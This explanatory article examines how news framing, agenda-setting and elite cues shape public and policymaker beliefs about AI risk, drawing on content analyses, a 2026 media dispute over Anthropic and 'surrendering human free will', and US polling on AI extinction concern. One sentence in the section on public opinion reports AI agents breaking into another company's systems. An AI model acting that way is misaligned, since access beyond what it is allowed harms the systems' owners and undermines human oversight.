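# How elite media framing shapes public and policymaker beliefs about AI risk

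## What are agenda-setting, framing and elite cues?

Media framing of AI risk is the way news stories, opinion articles and interviews present the dangers of artificial intelligence. The two broad groups of dangers are existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and immediate harms, which are already occurring or close at hand, such as job loss, bias, fraud and misinformation. Some people, such as translators who have lost work to AI, have experienced immediate harms themselves, but nobody has first-hand experience of existential risk, so people's beliefs about it come almost entirely from other people's accounts.

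Elite media are the outlets and programmes with outsized influence on officials, experts and other journalists: leading newspapers and news sites, prominent opinion pages, and widely followed interview podcasts. The term refers to who follows an outlet or programme, not to its quality or audience size. A tabloid can sell far more copies than a financial daily and still have less influence on the people who draft a minister's briefings.

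A message from such an outlet can influence a person's beliefs through the amount of coverage, what the coverage stresses, or the prominent people it shows taking sides. Political scientists and communication scholars call these routes agenda-setting, framing and elite cues. A single article can use all three. For example, a front-page story might report that a senator and a famous computer scientist want to halt the training of the largest AI models because they think humans may lose control of them. The story adds to the volume of AI coverage, emphasizes loss of control rather than medical benefits, and shows readers that the senator supports a halt.

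### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, through how much coverage each issue gets. The idea comes from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention the newspapers, magazines and television news available in the town gave to each campaign issue. In 1972, they reported a correlation of 0.97 between the voters' ranking of the issues and the ranking by coverage in major news items, where 1 would be complete agreement.

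That number is less decisive than it looks, because McCombs and Shaw correlated rankings of a handful of issues, not the news habits and worries of individual voters. With only seven issues, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The design also can't show the direction of influence. Editors may have been following their readers' worries, or editors and readers may both have been reacting to the same events.

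A decade later, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) still judged the evidence mixed and turned to experiments, reported in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*. They edited network newscasts so that some viewers saw extra stories about a particular problem over several days. For most of the problems tested, those viewers came to rate the problem as more important. The researchers also found a side effect called priming, in which coverage of an issue raises the weight people give that issue when they judge something else, typically a political leader. If AI fills the news before an election, voters may judge a president more by AI policy, even if their views on that policy haven't changed.

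Outlets set agendas for one another as well. Editors at smaller outlets watch the leading ones to decide what counts as news, and broadcasters book the guests whom newspapers have just quoted. When Stephen Reese and Lucig Danielian studied American drug coverage in 1986, they found *The New York Times* leading other news organisations onto the story of cocaine. For AI this makes the influence of elite media hard to trace. Someone who has never opened a leading newspaper may still get its choice of stories from local television, and a survey that asks only which papers people read will miss the connection. (Whether the media's agenda also becomes the legislature's is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

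Agenda-setting in this original sense does not describe what people conclude about an issue. Two people can agree that AI is among the most important issues facing the country, one because she fears it and the other because he wants more of it built. Research later moved from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their particular attributes. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe this change as bringing the field closer to the study of framing.

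### Framing

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others, and so suggests what the problem is and what should be done. Most scholars start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Salience is how important or present in mind something is to a person, as distinct from what they believe about it. Writers can make a point more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows.

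According to Entman, a frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgement and suggest remedies. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters presented certain civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four, and a single sentence can do several.

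The scheme also applies to AI. In a loss-of-control frame, the problem is that companies are building systems nobody can reliably direct. Commercial rivalry is the cause, the companies are behaving recklessly, and the remedy is a licence requirement or a pause. Someone who frames AI as a contest with China starts with the same laboratories and models, but sees the problem as falling behind, the cause as hesitation at home, and the remedy as building faster. Two articles using these frames could lead a reader to support opposite laws, even if the reader accepted every fact in both.

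A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. According to Entman, American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War contained a real debate, but only between going to war immediately and imposing sanctions, with war probably to follow. The coverage rarely presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. Few people heard the case for it, so few supported it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider other options. Entman warns reporters who think of themselves as objective that scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not challenge its dominant frame, and that an inattentive reader will probably take away only that frame.

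Researchers use the word "framing" in two different senses. The narrower one is a change of wording that leaves the facts identical. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same options were described by deaths (400 will die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do), 22 percent chose the certain one. An AI equivalent would be to tell one group that an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, and another group that the expert puts the chance of avoiding it at 95 percent.

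Most political framing is of the broader kind, in which communicators emphasise different considerations and so give people different information. Entman cites an example from Paul Sniderman and colleagues, in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question emphasised civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question emphasised public health. Articles about AI risk nearly always use this kind of framing. This makes their effects harder to interpret, because a reader who grows more worried after an article on loss of control may have responded to the emphasis or may simply have learned something.

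Readers also do not always adopt a text's frame, because they interpret it through ideas they already hold. Entman notes that someone with strong civil-libertarian convictions might reject mandatory testing however the question was put. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on framing through language and concluded that it is powerful but that its effects are "not inevitable", since people can reframe an issue for themselves.

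### The arithmetic of a framing effect

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which considerations a message stresses. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who did much of the work on how opposing frames compete, express the mechanism with a formula borrowed from the psychology of attitudes:

attitude = sum of (evaluation × weight)

The sum covers every consideration a person brings to the subject. The evaluation is how good or bad the subject looks on that consideration alone. The weight is how much that consideration matters to the person at the moment of judging. The weights add up to 1.

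A hypothetical reader rates advanced AI at +3 for medical benefit, −2 for job loss and −4 for loss of human control. At first she thinks mostly about medicine. Then she reads a long article about loss of control.

| Consideration | Evaluation | Weight before | Product before | Weight after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical benefit | +3 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Job loss | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
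| Loss of control | −4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| **Attitude** | | | **+0.1** | | **−0.8** |

Her attitude has gone from slightly favourable to clearly unfavourable, though none of her evaluations have changed. She is thinking more about loss of control, which she considers exactly as bad as she did before.

Persuasion in the ordinary sense would change her evaluations instead of the weights. Had the weights stayed at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the article would have had to move her view of loss of control from −4 to −8.5 to produce the same −0.8. A pollster who asks only whether she favours or opposes advanced AI cannot tell which of these changes occurred. A third possibility, probably a common one with existential risk, is that the reader had never considered loss of control, so its weight was zero and the article added a new consideration to the sum.

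The formula also shows why a framing effect can be short-lived. Under competitive framing, people see opposing frames together or in close succession, so an article on cancer research the next morning may return the weights to roughly where they began. That shift in weights would not by itself reverse a changed evaluation.

### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader, expert or other prominent figure that people use to reach a position without weighing the issue much themselves. For example, a voter with no opinion on licensing AI developers might oppose it after hearing that a trusted senator does.

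The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known account of how such signals spread, the receive-accept-sample (RAS) model, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People who engage more closely with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People tend to resist messages that clash with their political leanings if they know enough to notice the clash, and otherwise accept them. When they answer a survey question, they average the considerations that come to mind, and the most recently used come to mind first. On this view, people form many of their survey answers on the spot. The averaging closely resembles the weighted sum, with recency helping to set the weights.

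People who pay the most attention to politics hear the most elite messages, but they are also the best equipped to reject them. The effect of attention therefore depends on whether elites agree. Zaller's chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* opens with President Nixon's surprise announcement of wage and price controls in 1971, which commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised. Support should rise with political attention when elites agree in this way, but attentive partisans should diverge in their views when elites split along party lines. The model implies that a public quarrel over AI between party leaders would divide the best-informed voters first.

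Zaller's most telling evidence comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) argues that private reasoning would not easily produce this pattern, but two messages of unequal strength would. In his account, the stronger pro-war message reached both groups, while the weaker antiwar message reached mainly the more attentive one. He also cites a simpler case, the federal deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it very important in 2007, under George W. Bush, but the reverse was true by 2011, under Barack Obama.

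In the same essay, Zaller says he still thinks the model is sound, but that his book overstated how much of public opinion it explains. Leaders often consider what voters will punish when they choose their cues. President Kennedy privately expected to fail in Vietnam but believed he could not abandon it and win re-election, so his cue already partly reflected public opinion. Some people also defy cues. A number of Americans with strong views on abortion, for example, changed parties rather than positions. Feldman, Huddy and Marcus (2012), in *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*, add that opinion in the months before the 2003 Iraq war did not fit the model's predictions, and that people can sometimes evaluate information without a cue from party leaders.

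### What changes, and what counts as evidence

"The media changed people's minds about AI" can mean at least four things. The salience of AI has risen if more people name it when Gallup asks for the most important problem facing the country. A belief has changed if people now think AI is more likely to escape human control. A policy preference has changed if they come to favour a licensing law, and behaviour has changed if they write to a legislator or vote differently. None of these changes guarantees the next. Zaller reports Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour.

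Research on these changes often uses three kinds of evidence. The first is survey trends, which come from asking comparable samples the same question over time. They can show that opinion changed and roughly when, but they are poor at showing why. A year of alarming headlines about AI is usually also a year of new products and layoffs, and any of these could have changed opinion.

A correlation between following AI news and worrying about AI has several possible explanations. The news may worry people, worried people may seek out the news, or something else, such as education, may affect both. Interviewing the same people twice does not always reveal which explanation is right. In a study by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that Zaller discusses, the correlation between Americans' party loyalty and their views on abortion rose from 0.07 in 1982 to 0.22 in 1997. The rise alone could not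 show whether people had changed their views to suit their party or their party to suit their views.

A randomised experiment removes that ambiguity. Researchers randomly assign participants to read one article, another, or none, so the groups are alike on average and any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce must come from the reading. This is the only one of the three designs that isolates cause, and researchers have now used it with articles about AI. But the setting is unrealistic, because participants are asked to read the article and often answer questions minutes later. Outside the experiment, many of them would never have clicked on it, and those who did might have seen the opposite argument later that day.

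## How do leading news outlets portray AI risk?

Researchers study how news outlets portray AI risk through content analysis. They collect a large set of articles and record which risks each one mentions, whether its tone is favourable, and whom it quotes. Human coders once did all the recording, but language models now do much of it. Content analysis describes the messages available to readers but can't show whether anyone believed them.

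Most of the studies suggest that journalists write mainly about immediate harms and products that work badly, much less often about existential risk, and that they rely heavily on people from AI companies as sources. The evidence is thinnest for the most influential newspapers since 2023, the coverage that matters most for understanding elite media.

### From product news to warnings

Fears of losing control of AI have appeared in newspapers for decades. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about loss of control alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026). But for most of the 2010s, newspapers covered AI mainly as a business story. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined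 five major American papers from 2009 to 2018 and found that business and technology dominated. In Britain, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found in 2018 that industry products, initiatives or announcements prompted nearly 60 percent of articles. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

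Coverage then became more politicised and more critical. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2024) found this shift in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, though benefits still outweighed risks in the stories until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Roe and Perkins (2023) found that British headlines about generative AI swung between promises to solve social problems and warnings of imminent danger.

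### Which risks journalists write about

The fullest recent account of risk coverage is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers gathered 178,172 links to English-language articles mentioning AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They managed to retrieve the text of 31,252. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o do three jobs:

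1. Decide whether each article reported an effect of AI on people or society, good or bad. It found one in 20,935 articles.
2. Summarise every harmful effect. This produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles.
3. Put each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 existing lists of AI risks.

The researchers checked the model against labels they had assigned by hand. Its F1 score, a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for finding articles with effects and 0.90 for categorising harms. They also compared 50 articles with their summaries and judged 48 of the summaries sound.

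The two most common categories were socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as inequality and damage to cultural work, and malicious use, such as cyberattacks and targeted manipulation. Socioeconomic and environmental harms led in the United States, where 37.3 percent of the articles covered them, and in South Africa, with 44.6 percent. Malicious use led in the other four countries. Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, came last at 9.3 percent overall. (An article can fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100.)

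Allaham and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to classify the American outlets by political leaning. The table shows the share of articles from the most left-leaning and most right-leaning groups of outlets that covered each of four risks.

| Risk category | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
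| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets did. They reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. These stories all count as discrimination, but they involve different victims and would support quite different laws, so the category counts understate how far apart the two groups of outlets are.

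Coverage does not change steadily from left to right, however. Right-centre outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harms more than any other group (40.2 percent), and the right-leaning group is small, at about 460 of 7,893 American articles (5.8 percent). A few years earlier, Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines.

The missing articles are a more serious problem for studying elite media. The researchers retrieved only 17.5 percent of the articles they had links to, because the rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. They acknowledge that the sample does not capture outlets with paid subscriptions, although they took 31 of their 40 search terms from articles in *The New York Times*, a subscription paper. This excludes much of what senior officials read, including *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. The researchers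 suggest that free articles may well reach more people, so the findings are useful for understanding what the general public sees. But they are weak evidence about elite media, and the sample cannot show whether leading outlets give more or less room to existential risk.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, avoid that problem by using a library database that holds the articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Three trained graduate students coded all 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 that had AI as a central topic. Although the paper is dated 2026, its findings therefore describe elite coverage just before ChatGPT's release.

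Technical shortcomings were the drawback of AI that journalists mentioned most, appearing in 53 percent of articles. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 percent, bias or inequality in 25 percent, and fake news and deepfakes in 9 percent. Only five articles mentioned fear of mass job losses; a similar sample today would very likely include more.

*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) analysed coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* after ChatGPT's release and found that social and economic effects were the most common topics. The newspapers also placed responsibility for ethical problems on society more often than on individuals. In Entman's terms, this concerns both causes and remedies, since blaming institutions leads more naturally to regulation than blaming a careless user.

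### How much of the coverage is about existential risk?

Few studies have counted existential risk separately. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, did so across 27 countries over the same period. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of only environmental ones. Paywalls limited this study too, so the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted.

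Vicsek and colleagues studied three elite newspapers and found that only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A somewhat broader category, unforeseen risks or AI as a runaway train, reached 9 percent. Both findings predate the open letters and public warnings of 2023, so they probably understate later attention. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the leading subscription newspapers in 2025 or 2026.

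Coverage of existential risk is also hard to count, because the MIT list used in the six-country study has no category for it. A story about AI wiping out humanity goes under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with a story about a system that isn't capable or robust enough for its job. That category accounted for 20.0 percent of American articles, but this is not the share devoted to catastrophe. In examples from Allaham and colleagues, left-leaning outlets wrote about ChatGPT's weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about annihilation and loss of control over civilisation. A story about humans gradually surrendering decisions to AI would go under a different category, human-computer interaction.

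A topic can also be memorable even if it is rarely covered. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that between June 2020 and September 2023, journalists at *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil all compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a Virginia Tech thesis, lists existential risk among the main fears in that year's American coverage, along with disinformation, job displacement, bias and environmental costs. Neither finding shows what share of coverage discussed existential risk, but together they suggest that it was by then a familiar theme.

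Human extinction may get a small share of coverage partly because news is mostly about events. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Extinction lacks the date, victim and possible court case that make a deepfake fraud easy to report, so it tends to enter the news when somebody prominent talks about it. This makes the choice of speakers unusually important.

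### Who gets quoted, and in what tone

Elite coverage before ChatGPT was mildly favourable overall. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 46 percent of articles and costs in 37 percent, but the papers differed widely. *The Wall Street Journal* emphasised benefits in 58 percent of its articles and costs in 27 percent. *The New York Times* leaned slightly towards costs (43 percent to 38 percent), and *The Washington Post* leaned clearly towards them (50 percent to 29 percent).

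Tone also varied with the sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent emphasised benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that cited no one with such a stake. Three-quarters of the 208 articles cited someone from a business, while 35 cited politicians or government officials and eight cited activists.

Company sources may make coverage more positive, but the kind of story could explain part of the gap. A product launch is good news to begin with, and stories about it tend to quote the people launching the product. Reporters can also disagree with the people they quote. Among *New York Times* articles that cited only interested parties, 38 percent still emphasised drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism. At *The Wall Street Journal* the figure was 7 percent.

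Company voices still dominated coverage after ChatGPT's release. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted in *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned were from civil society organisations. Barakat also found that reporters called company employees "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that they usually cast people from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever those people had argued. Barakat works for a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology and does not report the number of articles sampled, so the percentages are best treated as approximate, but they fit the pattern in the older British work.

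Coverage of the industry's leaders is concentrated too. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring company Carma, analyzed 12,000 articles published in 500 outlets in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, and Elon Musk received 27 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is among the executives most associated with warnings about AI, received 4 percent.

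Some of the best-known warnings about existential risk come from the people building AI systems. News outlets that rely heavily on company sources could therefore carry more talk of catastrophe while leaving out people who would question the companies' account of it or their proposed solutions. Critics of industry sourcing have usually worried that it plays down risk, but it is less clear that it does so for existential risk.

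### The newsroom habits behind the frames

Reporters depend on AI companies, which control access to unreleased models and supply announcements and executives who are ready to talk. A reporter with a deadline that afternoon can use an announcement or an executive's comments more easily than the doubts of an academic who hasn't been allowed to test the system.

Journalists also distrust what AI companies tell them. Jasmine Sun, a writer on Silicon Valley who has contributed to *The Atlantic* and *The New York Times*, described this in a June 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She said that when she writes about what AI can do, editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?", and want a caveat saying so. She attributes this distrust to the cryptocurrency boom, when journalists heard grand promises that ended in fraud and disappointment. She also said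 that belief in existential risk has low status in journalism, and that colleagues mock people who hold it.

This is one writer's experience, though older coverage offers some support. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles in 2021 and 2022 more often described AI as falling short of its promises than as revolutionary. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, ran a headline with the words "hype doesn't always match reality".

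Scepticism about a company's claims is a reasonable starting point, since the company profits if people believe its product is powerful. But warnings about catastrophe usually depend on claims about capability, so an editor who discounts every such claim as advertising will also discount the danger, even when the claim is true. Sun suggests putting the same questions to people with no financial stake in the answer. If independent specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons share a company's concern, she argues, it probably isn't hype.

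Sun's account also complicates the idea that executives talk about danger to impress the public. She says that for years AI companies were mainly addressing investors and the small pool of researchers they hoped to hire. Many of those researchers cared about safety, she says, so even executives who didn't care much had a reason to sound as if they did. Those remarks stayed online, and a general audience eventually found them.

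Conflict is the other strong influence on these stories. Editors have long treated disagreement as newsworthy, and a quarrel between famous people gives an abstract subject characters and a plot. Barakat found that *The New York Times* repeatedly built AI stories around heroes and villains: Anthropic against OpenAI, the United States against China, humans against machines. Magalhães and Smit call a similar pattern "mediated technological drama" and argue that journalists are among its actors. They also found that reporters treated AI's arrival as inevitable and only its course as open. Magalhães thinks this has served the large technology companies because it leaves little room for people who want to refuse the technology altogether.

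These habits can combine in a single article. An executive warns of disaster, the reporter includes the warning because the executive is important, an editor asks for a line about commercial motives, and a rival executive disagrees. Readers learn much more about who is arguing with whom than about whether the warning is correct.

### The Axios report on "surrendering human free will"

On 25 November 2026, the American news site Axios published "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", which also ran as *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Mills (2026) described a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Executives at other companies pushed back. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman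 wanted people to keep "agency over the future".

Amodei replied on X the same day, as Castro (2026) reported for *Newsweek* in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said the original report had blurred the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The table compares the two accounts using Entman's four functions of a frame.

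| Function | Axios report | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Humans may give up decisions, and eventually free will, to superintelligent AI | People are confusing AI that governs with AI that carries out tasks |
| Diagnose the cause | A belief held by some Anthropic staff and associated with Amodei | Blurred reporting, and rivals who repeat slogans about human control |
| Pass moral judgement | Critics condemn a "handover" of society | Society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security |
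| Suggest a remedy | Keep humans in charge, with no particular law or rule proposed | Democratic oversight, limits on some uses, and human supervision of AI that builds AI |

Much of the framing in the Axios version comes from changing "some decision-making power" in the opening sentence to "human free will" in the headline. Nobody Mills quotes proposes giving up free will; the phrase comes from critics, who warn of a slippery slope. The remarks attributed to Amodei are narrower. In February, for example, he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

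Mills gave the report some balance by including Anthropic's statement that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight, and Amodei's remark that there are "many cases where we do want to stay in charge". Entman's warning to objective reporters applies here, because these qualifications do little to change the story's focus on a clash over surrender. Nearly everyone named in the report works for an AI company. The main exception is Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots.

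Amodei's reply does not settle the matter. He did not address his earlier remarks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out, and Axios told *Newsweek* that it stood by its reporting. Amodei instead framed the real question as where to limit automation. He also turned the charge of marketing on his competitors, accusing them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". His side had commercial interests too. A second Axios story that day, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), noted that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares had just dipped below their first-day price.

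The conflict frame obscured a fair amount of agreement. Castro observed that the executives might be less divided than their rhetoric suggested, since Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" and Amodei had taken much the same position. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* for the technology site The Next Web, reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with Amodei. A reader who saw only the first headline would probably have thought the industry was split over whether humans should stay in charge.

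By the next day, other outlets were using the phrase, partly because Amodei had to repeat it to reject it. The Straits Times and The Next Web put "surrender" and "free will" in headlines about his denial. Newsweek used the same post to present him as warning against handing control to AI.

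## What does the public believe about AI risk, and did coverage change it?

Far more Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic about it, and most say they are concerned that it could threaten human survival. But very few rank it among their most important issues. It is much harder to tell whether news coverage caused the worry, because as coverage became more critical, people were also starting to use AI at work, worrying about their jobs and, in 2026, learning that AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

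### Opinion in late 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) is the most careful comparison of recent polls. Max Roser, founder of the statistics website Our World in Data, compared five surveys that each used a random sample of American adults, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. Strong feelings are mostly negative too. In an October survey by Ipsos, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

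Several polls that autumn included direct questions about the dangers of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

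A September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found a similar mood. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press).

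People still see benefits in AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an index of AI sentiment that stood at 42 out of 100 in October. People expected AI to bring economic growth but not jobs. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which about 70 percent agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes but 61 percent supported AI research. Many people evidently hold both views at once, as the weighted-sum account of attitudes would predict.

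Most of this research is American. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from the United States and Britain and concluded that people in both countries may be more concerned than optimistic, while people in China and India are often more positive. In 2025 Pew asked its concerned-or-excited question in 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent of people were mainly concerned, and the share ranged from about half in the United States and Italy to 16 percent in South Korea. South Koreans presumably hear about the same companies and many of the same warnings, so knowing about AI does not by itself explain American worry.

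### How the question changes the answer

The table compares three surveys that offered people different choices. The middle row comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Survey | What it asked | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned or more excited about AI? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
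| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

Positive answers are nearly four times as common in the Quinnipiac poll as in the other two, partly because Quinnipiac offers no middle answer. People who see both sides must choose one or give no opinion, and many seem to choose the positive answer. Quinnipiac also asks about daily life, while Gallup asks about society in general. A newspaper could accurately report either that 9 percent of Americans think AI does more good than harm or that a third expect it to.

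People judge AI's effect on society much more harshly than its effect on themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6 percent considered AI mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1 percent considered it that risky for them personally. In an April 2026 Fox News poll (Balara, 2026), the share of voters who said AI hurt privacy was 50 points higher than the share who said it helped. When the question was about their own lives, the gap was 4 points.

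News coverage may explain this difference. Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed in 1984 that news mainly changes people's estimates of the risk to society, while their own experience shapes their estimates of the risk to themselves. The AI figures fit that idea, but they also fit people's general tendency to think that bad things happen to others.

Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser left out every poll that used an opt-in online panel, which anyone can join, because some members answer carelessly or dishonestly. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. Careless answers distort results most on questions about rare or extreme beliefs, such as those about human extinction.

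Questions about extinction are also very sensitive to wording. In March 2026, YouGov found 41 percent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, far fewer than Quinnipiac's 73 percent. Wording is a more likely explanation for the gap than YouGov's use of an opt-in panel, since careless answers would tend to push its figure up. Quinnipiac named AI and asked whether it "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than the claim that something will end the human race. Six months of news also separated the polls, so these two numbers can't show how much of the gap is due to wording and how much to time.

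### Being concerned and thinking it likely

Roser concludes from Quinnipiac's 73 percent that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is reasonable if "could" means the chance is above zero, but it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast. Concern depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much control people feel they have, as well as how probable they think it is. A parent may be very concerned about a 1 percent chance that a child's operation goes wrong, and a smoker may think lung cancer fairly likely without worrying much.

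In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is little more than a third of the share who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. The comparison is rough because the polls were conducted at different times and with different populations.

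An article can change how much readers worry about an AI catastrophe without changing how likely they think it is, or the reverse. Someone who reads a vivid account of AI takeover may feel more worried but still consider it a remote possibility. If a media study then asks only about concern, the result will look as though the article persuaded the reader that catastrophe is coming.

### How important do people think AI is?

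The Argument's poll also asked voters to name their top two issues, and 6 percent named AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not name it as a top-two issue. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

Jain's headline goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Voters worried about prices and healthcare can easily use their two choices on those issues, and someone who expects extinction in fifty years may sensibly vote on this year's rent. Some may also have given the extinction question little thought before answering. Zaller argues that people answer survey questions based on whatever comes to mind, which would explain how someone can call extinction likely in one answer and forget about it in the next.

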